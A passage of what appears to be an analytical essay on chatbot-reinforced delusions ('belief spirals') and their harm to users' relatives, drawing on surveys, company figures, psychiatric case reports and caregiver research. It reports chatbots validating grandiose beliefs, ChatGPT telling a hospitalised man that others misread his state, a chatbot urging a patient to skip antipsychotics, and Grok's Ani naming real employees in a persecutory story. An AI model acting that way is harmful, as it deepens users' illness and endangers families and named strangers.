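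The decline of spiralism also followed changes in the product. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 but brought it back within days. Posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired the model again in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's summary of a report by The Verge. By March 2026, about half the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about spirals. If the movement had grown mainly by persuasion, it should have depended less on one model. But about half of the original accounts were still devoted to the subject that summer, so some believers did not need GPT-4o to keep going.

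### What forums did about the posts

The best published figure comes from r/accelerate, a subreddit for people who want faster AI progress. Its moderators announced in 2025 that they had quietly banned "over 100" users who thought they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator who said such users had become more common that month and called chatbots "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for lavish flattery). The moderators are AI enthusiasts and have no obvious reason to exaggerate AI's harms. But they were judging strangers by their posts, and some of those banned may have been joking, playing a role, or ill for reasons unrelated to a chatbot.

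Ordinary subreddits also removed spiral posts quickly, according to Lopez. The people who posted them often then founded their own subreddits. A ban therefore protects the forum's readers but can leave the user in a community where nearly everyone agrees with them and other chatbots reply to their chatbot's messages.

Ridicule can have the same effect. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* reports that spiral talk divides AI forums, where some users ask for spiral prompts and get mocked, while others complain that the talk is cult-like. The CivAI article quotes a user who says people on r/chatgpt bullied them badly and that "This is why I isolate and only talk to ai basically now". Another user, after coming out of a spiral, posted an apology to the forum, saying that none of their claims had been accurate and asking readers to be patient with others going through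 the same thing.

### Ordinary AI text

Most of the AI text that moderators reject probably has nothing to do with belief spirals. Someone who has a chatbot write an essay to save time may not care whether it is true. Rules against AI text still affect people in belief spirals, because moderators see the submission but not the conversations behind it.

LessWrong, the forum where Lopez published the first article, doesn't let first-time writers submit any AI text. Its guideline for established users is to spend at least one minute on every 50 words they write with AI help, or at least an hour on a 3,000-word essay that a chatbot can produce almost at once. The guideline asks authors to do some of the work that would otherwise fall on readers.

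In a discussion of the policy, a LessWrong moderator worried that AI text would corrode the forum's culture, because people who post something implicitly vouch that it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation. Relying on posters to vouch for what they post works well against lazy submissions but less well against someone in a belief spiral, who may have spent hundreds of hours on a theory and will vouch for all of it sincerely.

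Strict rules have drawbacks for newcomers as well. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new LessWrong member describes reading the rejected posts and being surprised that moderators had turned down so many because they were, or were suspected to be, written by AI. The member supported the rule but worried about the edge cases.

Academic archives have faced a similar influx. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers before peer review, stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, including those that tested or proposed AI models and those that offered theories about the future of AI. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give the archive time to write a policy. Some of the rejected theories may have come out of belief spirals, but Cohen's reasons concern the volume of AI papers in general, so the pause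 is not evidence of harm from spirals.

### Strangers named or contacted

Some users send messages directly to the people they hold responsible for what happens to a chatbot. When OpenAI first retired GPT-4o, an employee who posts on X as "roon" received quite a few private messages asking for its return. He found it "hair raising" that many were clearly written by GPT-4o, according to the CivAI article. The episode is good evidence of unsolicited contact but weaker evidence of belief spirals, since a person can miss a product, or even grieve for it, without believing anything false.

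*The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a partly AI-written post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more serious allegation: that users sent OpenAI staff death threats in the model's words. The post says the story is extensively documented and cites Lopez's first article as the factual record. Lopez's two articles describe the campaign to restore GPT-4o but mention no death threats, so the allegation remains unconfirmed.

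A chatbot can also bring real people into a story they know nothing about. Brinsa retells a BBC investigation into the case of Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland who, after his cat died, spent hours a day talking to Ani, a character in xAI's Grok. Ani told him that xAI employees were monitoring them and named real people connected to the company. He reportedly took the names as evidence that the story was true. Later Ani told him that people were coming to kill him and make it look like suicide. He went outside at three in the morning with a hammer and a knife, but nobody was there. He has since said that he could have hurt someone.

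The employees in Hourican's case came to no reported harm, and passers-by were probably in the most danger that night. Cases in which a user stalked or attacked a named person are much more serious, but his shows that a stranger can become part of a persecutory belief after doing very little.

### Colleagues, experts and congregations

Much of the evidence about outsiders concerns Reddit, partly because public posts are easy to find. An email to a physicist, a tip to a newspaper or a meeting with a manager leaves no public record unless someone involved describes it. Some chat logs show users trying to found a church or alert the authorities, but they can't show how a congregation or an official responded.

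Published accounts mostly mention workplaces in passing. The man who told his wife he had broken mathematics and physics also lost his job, so his employer presumably saw some of what she saw, but Futurism focused on the family. A 2025 article by Wilkins, listed in Gwern's *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory*, says more about how colleagues reacted. Its headline reports that peers of a prominent OpenAI investor thought he was having a mental health crisis related to ChatGPT, and one of them found it "kind of disturbing even to watch". The remark shows distress among people who knew him professionally, though their impression of his health is not a diagnosis.

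Spiralist posts on LinkedIn could do further damage if an employer or client saw them. Scientists who receive a chatbot-written theory could lose hours checking it, much as the wives in press accounts had to read pages of generated argument. Both harms are plausible, but any estimate of how often they happen would be a guess.

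## Reports collected from relatives, and the problem of counting

The Human Line Project, a support group, put a form on its website for anyone who thought a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Unlike press accounts, these reports did not depend on journalists choosing which families to write about. The group collected answers from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, removed identifying details and passed the data to King's College London. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. The group's chief executive is a co-author, but the King's College researchers did the coding and analysis independently.

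The group received 237 responses and kept 185 after discarding those that were empty, duplicated or too lacking in detail. Of these, 95 are first-hand reports from users. The other 90 are second-hand: 40 from first-degree relatives (parents, siblings or children), 27 from partners, 8 from friends, 3 from ex-partners, 3 from in-laws and 9 from other people.

Two raters with clinical experience read each report. They marked each feature, such as delusions or job loss, as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third rater settled disagreements. The published counts include only features marked present, so a count of zero means nobody clearly mentioned the feature, though it may still have occurred.

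The median age of the users was 35, and 68% of the reports involved ChatGPT. The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, most often grandiose ones. In 50 of those 102, the report also clearly described a chatbot validating the belief. These 50 are the closest match to a belief spiral, and many of the others describe other problems, such as compulsive use or depression. The true number of spirals is probably higher, because relatives often don't see the conversations. Most of the start dates people gave for the harm fell between April and September 2025, the six months that began with OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update. Morrin and colleagues note that this may only reflect growing use of chatbots.

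### Where users and relatives differ

The two groups gave very different pictures of family life and similar ones of hospital treatment.

| Outcome | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 29 (30.5%) | 76 (84.4%) |
| Loss of insight | 21 (22.1%) | 54 (60.0%) |
| Relationship breakdown | 18 (18.9%) | 43 (47.8%) |
| Divorce | 0 | 11 (12.2%) |
| Loss of child custody | 0 | 5 (5.6%) |
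| Financial loss | 6 (6.3%) | 11 (12.2%) |
| Job loss | 13 (13.7%) | 18 (20.0%) |
| Loss of home | 9 (9.5%) | 8 (8.9%) |
| Hospital admission | 19 (20.0%) | 20 (22.2%) |
| Involuntary admission | 8 (8.4%) | 8 (8.9%) |

All 11 divorces were in the second-hand group, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the divorces were distributed at random among the 185 reports, this would happen only about one time in 4,000.

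One possible reason for the differences is that users in a delusion often don't recognise that anything is wrong, which psychiatrists call loss of insight. Morrin and colleagues suggest this to explain why relatives reported more delusional beliefs. It could also explain the gap in reported isolation, since someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may not feel alone. It explains the difference in divorce less well, because even users with little insight know whether they are divorced. However, they may not blame the chatbot for the divorce, and so might leave it out of a report about chatbot harm.

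Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may write in about the more severe or conspicuous cases. If so, hospital admission should be much more common in their reports than in first-hand ones, but the rates are almost the same. Admission is an imperfect measure of severity because people who don't recognize that they are ill often refuse treatment. But the rates of involuntary admission are also nearly identical, so the second-hand cases were probably not far more severe overall.

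The questions probably account for much of the gap in isolation. Relatives had to answer whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and they also got a list of harms to tick that included isolation, divorce and loss of child custody. Prompts like these can change results a great deal. For example, 54.7% of the first-hand reports mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the second-hand reports, and the relatives' form did not ask about diagnoses. That 46-percentage-point gap is almost as large as the 54-point gap in isolation.

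Users in the first-hand reports were also younger, with a median age of 30 against 38 in the second-hand reports, and 12 of them were under 18. The raters recorded only 10 users in the first-hand group as married, compared with 21 in the second-hand group. The first-hand group therefore probably had fewer users who could get divorced or lose custody of a child.

The gap in relationship breakdown is harder to dismiss. The relatives' form had no box for it, although it asked a closely related question about real-world relationships. A partner is also well placed to know that a relationship has ended and may have ended it. It is reasonable to conclude that users' own reports miss some of the damage to families, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much they miss.

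### Why 11 divorces do not give a divorce rate

Dividing the 11 divorces by the 90 second-hand reports gives a misleading divorce rate of 12% for belief spirals, because some of the reports came from teenagers' parents, friends of single people and others with no marriage to report on. Dividing by the 21 users recorded as married gives 52%, which looks more careful but is probably even more misleading.

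The raters could record someone as married only if the report showed it. A wife writing about her divorce makes the marriage clear, but a sister writing about her brother's delusions may never mention his wife. The 21 therefore leave out an unknown number of marriages, which are more likely to have survived than the ones counted. Some of the 11 may not be among the 21, since a rater could reasonably record a divorced man as single.

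Both calculations also start from people who chose to report harm. A couple who got through a bad month and stayed together have little reason to fill in the form, so the 11 divorces could have come from 50 affected marriages or from 50,000. To find a divorce rate, researchers would have to identify a group of married people in belief spirals, follow all of them for a fixed period, and compare them with similar couples unaffected by a spiral.

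### Harm to the relatives themselves

The relatives' form had 13 items, almost all about the user: age, country, chatbot, whether the user thought the AI was alive, and how the user's behaviour changed. The only item about the relatives themselves was their connection to the user. No question covered their sleep, health, money or safety, or whether there were children at home.

The question on harm was "What is the type of harm caused?" and did not specify to whom. A wife who had lost her savings could tick "Financial Loss", and the results would show her loss as an outcome for her husband. Four second-hand reports describe a user's death by suicide. The study counts these deaths but does not measure how they affected the people who reported them.

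The category "harm to others" is one of the weakest measures in the study. Only five reports fall into it, three first-hand and two second-hand. The list of harms had no box for violence or threats, so a relative had to mention them unprompted.

The raters also struggled to agree on which reports described harm to others. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa was 0.74 for hospital admission but 0.27 for harm to others, the lowest of any item. The raters gave the same answer on harm to others for 93.5% of reports, but agreement that high is easy to reach when almost every report is marked "not mentioned". They disagreed on about 12 reports, more than twice the five they finally counted. That count is therefore unreliable and doesn't show that violence is rare.

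### Studies of companion users

Researchers find much less damage to relationships when they study people who use chatbots for company than when they study people who report harm. Such use is common. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 53% turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is about one adult in seven, and 39% said its advice on their romantic or sexual relationships had been helpful. These are the users' own assessments, and their partners might have judged the advice differently.

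*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examined 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Coders looked for harm with a meaningful link to the chatbot and found it in 12 histories (10.5%), but most of it was distress, anger or dependency in the user, and they recorded only one divorce.

This method can detect only what a user types. A man is unlikely to tell his companion app that his wife has stopped sleeping, and he can't report a divorce that happens after the history ends. Many of the histories were also so short that they were unlikely to show a marriage failing. Of the 63 people whose files had usable dates, half had a history spanning 0.1 days or less, which is under three hours.

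In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 1,506 top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a subreddit for people with AI partners. The model classified 2.0% of the posts (about 30) as reporting damaged human relationships and 3.1% (about 47) as reporting improved ones. But 91% of the posts did not address the effect on human relationships, so 2.0% is not the share of members whose relationships suffered. Among the posts that did address it, about 22% reported damage.

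The posts probably understate the harm, because the subreddit exists to support these relationships and the most popular posts tend to be favourable. Most posts (72%) came from people who were single or did not mention a human partner. Moderators also ban discussion of AI sentience, which would keep out many people like the spiralists on other forums. Agreement between the first language model's classifications and a second model's was only moderate.

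These studies are good evidence that having an AI companion doesn't usually lead to a visible family crisis. They are much weaker evidence about belief spirals, because people can be fond of a chatbot without believing anything false. Their low figures therefore don't contradict the high ones from the Human Line Project, whose contributors all came forward because something had gone wrong.

### What the companies have measured

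Researchers need the total number of users to estimate how common belief spirals are, and AI companies have the best data. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the public's ignorance to the companies' "intentional opacity".

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change significantly as its methods improved.

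It also warned about false positives, which are a serious problem when the condition being counted is rare. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 out of 10 million users have symptoms of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 1,800 people with symptoms and about 5,000 without. That is about 6,800 users in total, or 0.07%, but only about a quarter of them have symptoms.

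The 0.07% figure can miss a user who is calmly certain that he has overturned physics, because he may show no sign of an emergency. It also includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT, since people with psychosis use chatbots too.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, led the study. In 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusional belief or making up information. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is probably too low, because people seldom return to a conversation to describe what they did next.

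The similarity between the 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users with symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly. One person in a spiral can have dozens of conversations in a week, so a share of conversations can't be converted into a share of people unless we know how many conversations each person had.

### How gambling and alcohol researchers count affected others

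Neither company's figures include the user's family. Researchers who study gambling and drinking have long had the same problem, so they survey "affected others", people harmed by someone else's habit. They ask a random sample of adults whether another person's drinking or gambling has harmed them in the past year. Those who say yes give their relationship to that person and say which harms on a list they experienced, such as lost money, arguments, fear or missed work. Laslett and colleagues used this approach in an Australian report, *The Range and Magnitude of Alcohol's Harm to Others* (2010).

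A random sample includes people who suffered no harm, so the share who report harm is an estimate for the whole population, which a form filled in by volunteers cannot provide. The method still relies on respondents to judge the cause, and a husband may blame drinking for a marriage that was failing anyway.

Researchers can also estimate how many people each problem gambler affects. Goodwin, Browne and colleagues put the number at six in *A typical problem gambler affects six others* (2017). Multiplying the number of problem gamblers by six gives a rough total of people affected, although some people will be counted more than once because they are close to more than one gambler.

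For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, of a roughly representative global sample of over 2,000 people. In its *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, 13.7% of respondents said they had seen AI have reality-distorting effects on a close friend or partner. When the question also covered relatives, colleagues, acquaintances and online contacts, nearly 60% said they knew someone who had shared or shown signs of a deeply concerning experience with a chatbot.

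These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. Even if everyone in the world used ChatGPT and each user flagged by OpenAI had six close friends and relatives, only about 0.4% of people would be close to a flagged user in a given week. The survey result is more than 30 times higher, partly because respondents could include anything they had ever seen, and "reality-distorting" could cover a friend who trusts a chatbot's bad advice on vitamins. Respondents were also reporting what they had seen in someone else, which may not have harmed the respondents themselves.

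A better survey would describe a belief spiral in plain words, limit the question to the past year, and ask how it harmed the respondent. It would also need a very large sample. If the true share is 0.4%, a survey of 2,000 people would include about eight real cases. If 1% of the other respondents ticked the wrong box, there would also be about 20 false reports.

### A rough estimate

Until someone runs such a survey, any count of the people close to a user in a belief spiral can only be a rough guess. The guess below starts with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which an OpenAI executive put at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

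| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Company figure |
| Share flagged for possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.07% | Company estimate from 2025, assumed unchanged |
| Flagged users | 840,000 | 840,000 | Calculated |
| Share of these with real symptoms | 1 in 4 | All | Assumption |
| Share of these whose false belief ChatGPT reinforces | 1 in 10 | All | Assumption |
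| Users in a belief spiral | 21,000 | 840,000 | Calculated |
| Close relatives and partners per user | 2 | 6 | Assumption; the 6 is borrowed from gambling |
| People close to a user in a belief spiral | 42,000 | About 5 million | Calculated |

The high estimate is 120 times the low one, and neither is a firm limit. Both leave out users of other chatbots and users who hold false beliefs but show no signs of psychosis or mania. Both cover a single week. In the Morrin study, symptoms lasted a median of four months, so if cases start at a steady rate and last about that long, the number of new cases in a year would be about three times the weekly figure.

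The high case, however, is implausible because it assumes that every flagged user is ill and that ChatGPT reinforces a false belief in all of them. The share it reinforces may also have fallen since 2025. OpenAI said that its October 2025 update had cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The low case comes to about 1 user in 57,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 implied by Lopez's estimate of spiralism cases. The match is partly luck, because different guesses would have given a different low case.

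The table also counts everyone close to the user, whether or not they were harmed. One brother may lose his savings while another only hears about the episode months later. To estimate how many relatives were harmed from the figures of 42,000 or 5 million, researchers would need to know what share of them suffer and how badly, and nobody has measured that.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of flagged users whose false beliefs ChatGPT reinforces, which differs tenfold between the two cases. OpenAI could narrow that range by having clinicians review a random sample of flagged conversations and publishing the results. The number of relatives per user differs only threefold, but OpenAI can't find it in its chat logs, so someone would have to ask the families.

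## Psychiatric case reports and hospital records

Psychiatrists often ask a patient's family about the illness, because someone in psychosis may not be able to describe it reliably. Case reports, in which doctors describe a single patient, therefore contain some of the best-checked information about who was near the user when a belief spiral became an illness. They usually end with the patient's recovery and leave out what happened to the relatives.

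Headline numbers overstate how many psychiatric case reports there are. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes an analysis of 35 reported instances, but its list includes opinion articles, a review of press stories and a survey of 1,004 Chinese students.

### A partner and a friend at the emergency department

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the best documented case. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history came to a British emergency department with his partner and a friend, who had been worried about him for a week. The episode had started after an event where he took a large dose of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had slept about five hours in six nights, and he believed that his brain had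 been rewired and perfected. His partner described long, emotionally intense conversations with ChatGPT that seemed to reinforce these ideas.

In the transcript the man later gave the doctors, ChatGPT offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it also wrote, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked why he was in hospital, it replied that other people could easily interpret his experience as a mental health crisis, and that he was in a space "too vast for most people to hold". This reply gave him a reason to discount the two people who had brought him in. He wrote afterwards that he had started "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors".

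He refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and on the ward he agreed to take the drug. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and the staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over two weeks and went home for a while, then spent another six weeks in a private unit. While at home, he recognised that the chatbot had contributed to conflict with his family. His partner told the crisis team, "we do not want him on ChatGPT".

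Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode. He was also under stress from gambling debts and a parent's death. Shah and Morrin don't describe the family conflict or say how his partner coped during those months.

### Parents and a chatbot called Noah

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. His parents helped him take another antipsychotic, paliperidone. After six weeks he had hardly improved, and his parents told the clinic that he was becoming secretive and avoiding people.

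They had noticed the change but apparently didn't know the reason. A peer-support worker who got on well with him found out that he spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah and described as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot had agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and had encouraged him to skip doses.

With his and his parents' agreement, the doctors replaced the tablets with injections, which soon became monthly. They avoided arguing about whether Noah was right and talked instead about the harm its advice had done. Over about three months his delusions weakened, he used the chatbot less, and he complained that it had misled him. Because he was getting the injections while also using the chatbot less, it's unclear how much each contributed to his improvement. The monthly injections probably also spared his parents some arguments over tablets,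 though Palaniyappan and Krishnadas don't discuss this.

### Relatives inside the delusion

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who found her husband emotionally distant and began discussing the marriage with a chatbot. Over several months the conversations grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She spoke to her husband less, and they quarrelled more. The chatbot's replies were so close to what she wished he would say that she developed the delusion that he was secretly writing them. She later came to suspect that she was under surveillance and that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

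Her symptoms went away over some weeks of treatment, but the problems in her marriage remained. Treuer and Incze give her view of her husband but not his view of her. They also don't say how he or the couple's two-year-old, who was often ill, fared.

The delusion can also be about a relative who has died. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated a 26-year-old medical professional who believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself and that ChatGPT could help her reach it. Her family had lost him too, but the case report mentions her mother only as having an anxiety disorder.

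*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness and bizarre behaviour. They confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home, where her parents presumably provided much of her care. She later became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorder, and had probably had a viral infection and been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks when she fell ill.

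### Two searches of hospital records

Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so researchers have also searched ordinary patient records. Østergaard's group in Denmark looked for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" in the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the group found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful effects on their mental illness. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, while others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some other patients seemed to benefit from chatbots, for example by using them for company when lonely. Østergaard calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down.

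Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care and had notes dated between December 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 73 had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. The raters sorted them into three groups:

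| Group | Patients | In a first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use seemed to worsen the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI appeared in a delusion, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen, 24 had a history of outpatient treatment and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so the 61% figure doesn't mean that most patients were previously healthy. The figure may be too high, because staff probably ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic and so are more likely to hear about a chatbot. If it is roughly right, many of the families were dealing with psychosis for the first time and may not have recognised the signs or known where to get help.

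Neither study recorded harm to relatives. The Danish group looked for effects on the patient's own illness, and Bergson and colleagues report only demographic details, diagnoses and past treatment. The notes probably contain more, since staff often record who came with a patient, who lives at home and whether anyone called the police. The Vanderbilt raters had already reviewed the records of all 73 patients, so collecting this information for the 28 would have taken little extra work.

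### Cause, amplifier or theme

Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can start a psychosis, can only worsen one, or only supplies the theme of the delusions. The answer matters to relatives because it bears on how much of the harm they suffered would have happened without the chatbot.

Pierre and colleagues read the chat logs of the woman whose brother had died and concluded that ChatGPT had clearly helped her delusions to form. This gives some support to Østergaard's view that chatbots can trigger delusions. But she was also taking a prescribed stimulant, had hardly slept and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Pierre and colleagues warn that people described in the press as having no psychiatric history may have had similar risk factors that nobody looked for. The Vanderbilt raters judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in 3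 of the 28 cases. If chatbots can do this, a marriage could end because of an illness that the husband or wife would not otherwise have had.

Chatbots may more often worsen an existing illness than cause a new one, and the Vanderbilt raters classified 18 of the 28 cases as worsening. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that early symptoms may lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, which then makes the symptoms worse. If so, the family would have faced an illness even without the chatbot, but perhaps a milder or shorter one. Relatives could then see chatbot use, like lost sleep, as something worth limiting alongside treatment.

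A chatbot may also be only the subject of a delusion, not its cause. Caldwell and Ho (2025) note in *Machine madness* that delusions often reflect the themes of the patient's society. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot are good evidence that this happens. The woman whose brother had died also relapsed three months later, and that time her delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. If the chatbot was only a theme, a delusion about something else would have frightened her relatives just as much.

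This last view doesn't fit the two cases in which a chatbot argued against medication, because a television can't answer a patient's questions about olanzapine. Even if drugs alone caused the British man's mania, a chatbot that delayed his treatment could have prolonged what his partner had to deal with. The delay was probably short, because he accepted olanzapine when he was admitted to the ward. The 19-year-old improved little over six weeks, and his parents had to deal with the effects.

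If chatbots cause psychosis, new cases should be more common among heavy users than among otherwise similar people who rarely use them. If chatbots only worsen existing psychosis, the number of new cases should stay the same, but episodes should last longer or recur more often. If they only supply the theme of the delusions, only the content of the delusions should change.

Testing the first prediction is difficult because heavy use can be an early symptom. Researchers would need to compare dated chat logs with the dates of the first signs of illness, and it is often a relative who remembers when someone stopped sleeping. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes one group's interest in using such logs. National statistics are unlikely to help if the effect is rare, because 3 possible cases among more than 200,000 patients would be too few to distinguish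 from ordinary year-to-year variation.

A randomised trial could test whether chatbots worsen psychosis. Doctors could offer half of a group of recovering patients a plan to limit their chatbot use, then compare relapses and relatives' distress between the two halves. Until someone runs such studies, *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, seems right to conclude that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

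### What families face when someone becomes psychotic

Nobody has measured caregiver burden among the relatives of people with AI-associated psychosis. The best available estimate comes from research on families of people with psychosis in general, most of it done before chatbots were common.

Cham, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Caregiver Burden among Caregivers of Patients with Mental Illness*, combined the results of 26 studies and estimated that 36% of people caring for someone with psychosis experience burden (95% confidence interval 27% to 45%). This figure is rough because the pooled percentages come from average questionnaire scores, not a direct count of burdened carers, and results across all the mental illnesses covered ranged from 3% to 87%. The reviewers also rated 24 of the 39 studies they examined as having a high risk of bias.

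Many of those carers were looking after someone with a long-standing illness, but *Carer subjective burden after first-episode psychosis* (Charles, Kirkbride and colleagues, 2020) describes burden as common in first episodes too. *Psychoeducation for caregivers of patients with first psychotic episode* (Magay and Kuzminova, 2025) reports significant distress in a group of 48 carers, 40 of them women. It also reports strained family relationships in 25.4% and withdrawal, conflict or similar social problems in 32.9%. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 48, so it is unclear exactly what they measure.

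Most people with psychosis are not violent, and they are more likely than the general population to be victims of violence. *Caregiver Reports of Patient-Initiated Violence in Psychosis* cites a large UK study of first-episode psychosis in which nearly 40% of patients were aggressive at first contact with services, and a little more than one in five were physically violent. Families often seek help when behaviour is at its most alarming, so the rates at other times are probably lower.

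When violence does happen, relatives are often the victims. *Prevalence of violence by people living with severe mental illness* (Wildman, MacManus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies, mostly of people with schizophrenia or related disorders. In the surveys with a separate figure for physical violence in the past year, 24% to 45% of relatives reported it. Most of it was less serious. In a survey of 400 parents, 34% reported minor physical violence and 8.5% reported severe violence. In another survey, 24% of mothers had been victims in the past year, compared with 17% of fathers, 11% of spouses and 5% of brothers.

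Rates over the whole course of an illness are higher. *Informal Caregiving Relationships in Psychosis* puts them at 50% to 60% of carers in some studies. Wildman and colleagues found that most of the studies did not fully address who had agreed to take part, so these surveys may overrepresent families in difficulty. They list effects including distress, post-traumatic stress symptoms and, in some families, a permanent break. Many relatives kept supporting the person even when at risk themselves.

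These figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to belief spirals. Many people in a spiral never become psychotic, and the figures provide little information about their families. Parents also made up 73% of the relatives in the review, while spouses and partners made up only 9%. Partners made up 30% of the relatives and friends who reported to the Human Line Project. Wildman and colleagues also excluded studies that dealt only with violence between partners, so their review is least informative about the husbands and wives who appear most often in press accounts.

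### Can a relative come to share the belief?

People sometimes adopt the delusion of a relative who has psychosis. Psychiatrists call this folie à deux, French for "madness of two", or shared psychotic disorder. It typically develops between people who have been close for a long time and are cut off from others. *Hallucinations as the Primary Presenting Feature in "Folie à Famille"* describes an isolated family of three in which the husband fell ill first, followed by his wife and son. It reports that 1.7% to 2.6% of psychiatric hospital admissions involve a shared delusion.

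The consequences for the second person can be serious. Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026), in *Folie à deux*, report on a 68-year-old mother and her 38-year-old son who lived together in rural isolation. They shared delusions about their bodies, refused solid food, lost weight and were both hospitalized. Shared delusions can also develop between people who live apart. Castelao-Almodovar, Arce de la Riva and colleagues (2025), in *Shared psychosis at a distance*, describe a 59-year-old woman who took on her sister's persecutory beliefs over five years, mainly by telephone.

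Dohnány and colleagues use the phrase "technological folie à deux" to describe a chatbot taking the place of the second person, though they make no strong claim that the chatbot believes anything. *Speaking to no one* also treats folie à deux as a comparison, not as a literal transfer of belief. The phrase is therefore not evidence that relatives adopt chatbot users' delusions.

No published chatbot case appears to show a relative adopting the user's delusion. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the samples are small and such cases are less likely to be reported. At the usual rate of shared delusions, 1.7% to 2.6%, we would expect fewer than one example among the 28 Vanderbilt patients. A relative who shared the delusion would also be unlikely to take the user to hospital or complain to a journalist. Shared delusions may still be rare among chatbot users, since they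 usually grow between people who are isolated together, whereas belief spirals often drive a user and a doubting spouse apart.

A couple could also reach the same belief without one persuading the other, if a chatbot encouraged each of them. The wife whose husband urged her to talk to ChatGPT saw only flattery, but a more receptive spouse might have received the same encouragement he did. Doctors would then need both partners' chat logs to work out whether the second partner's belief came from the first partner or the chatbot.

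## What chatbots say about the people around the user

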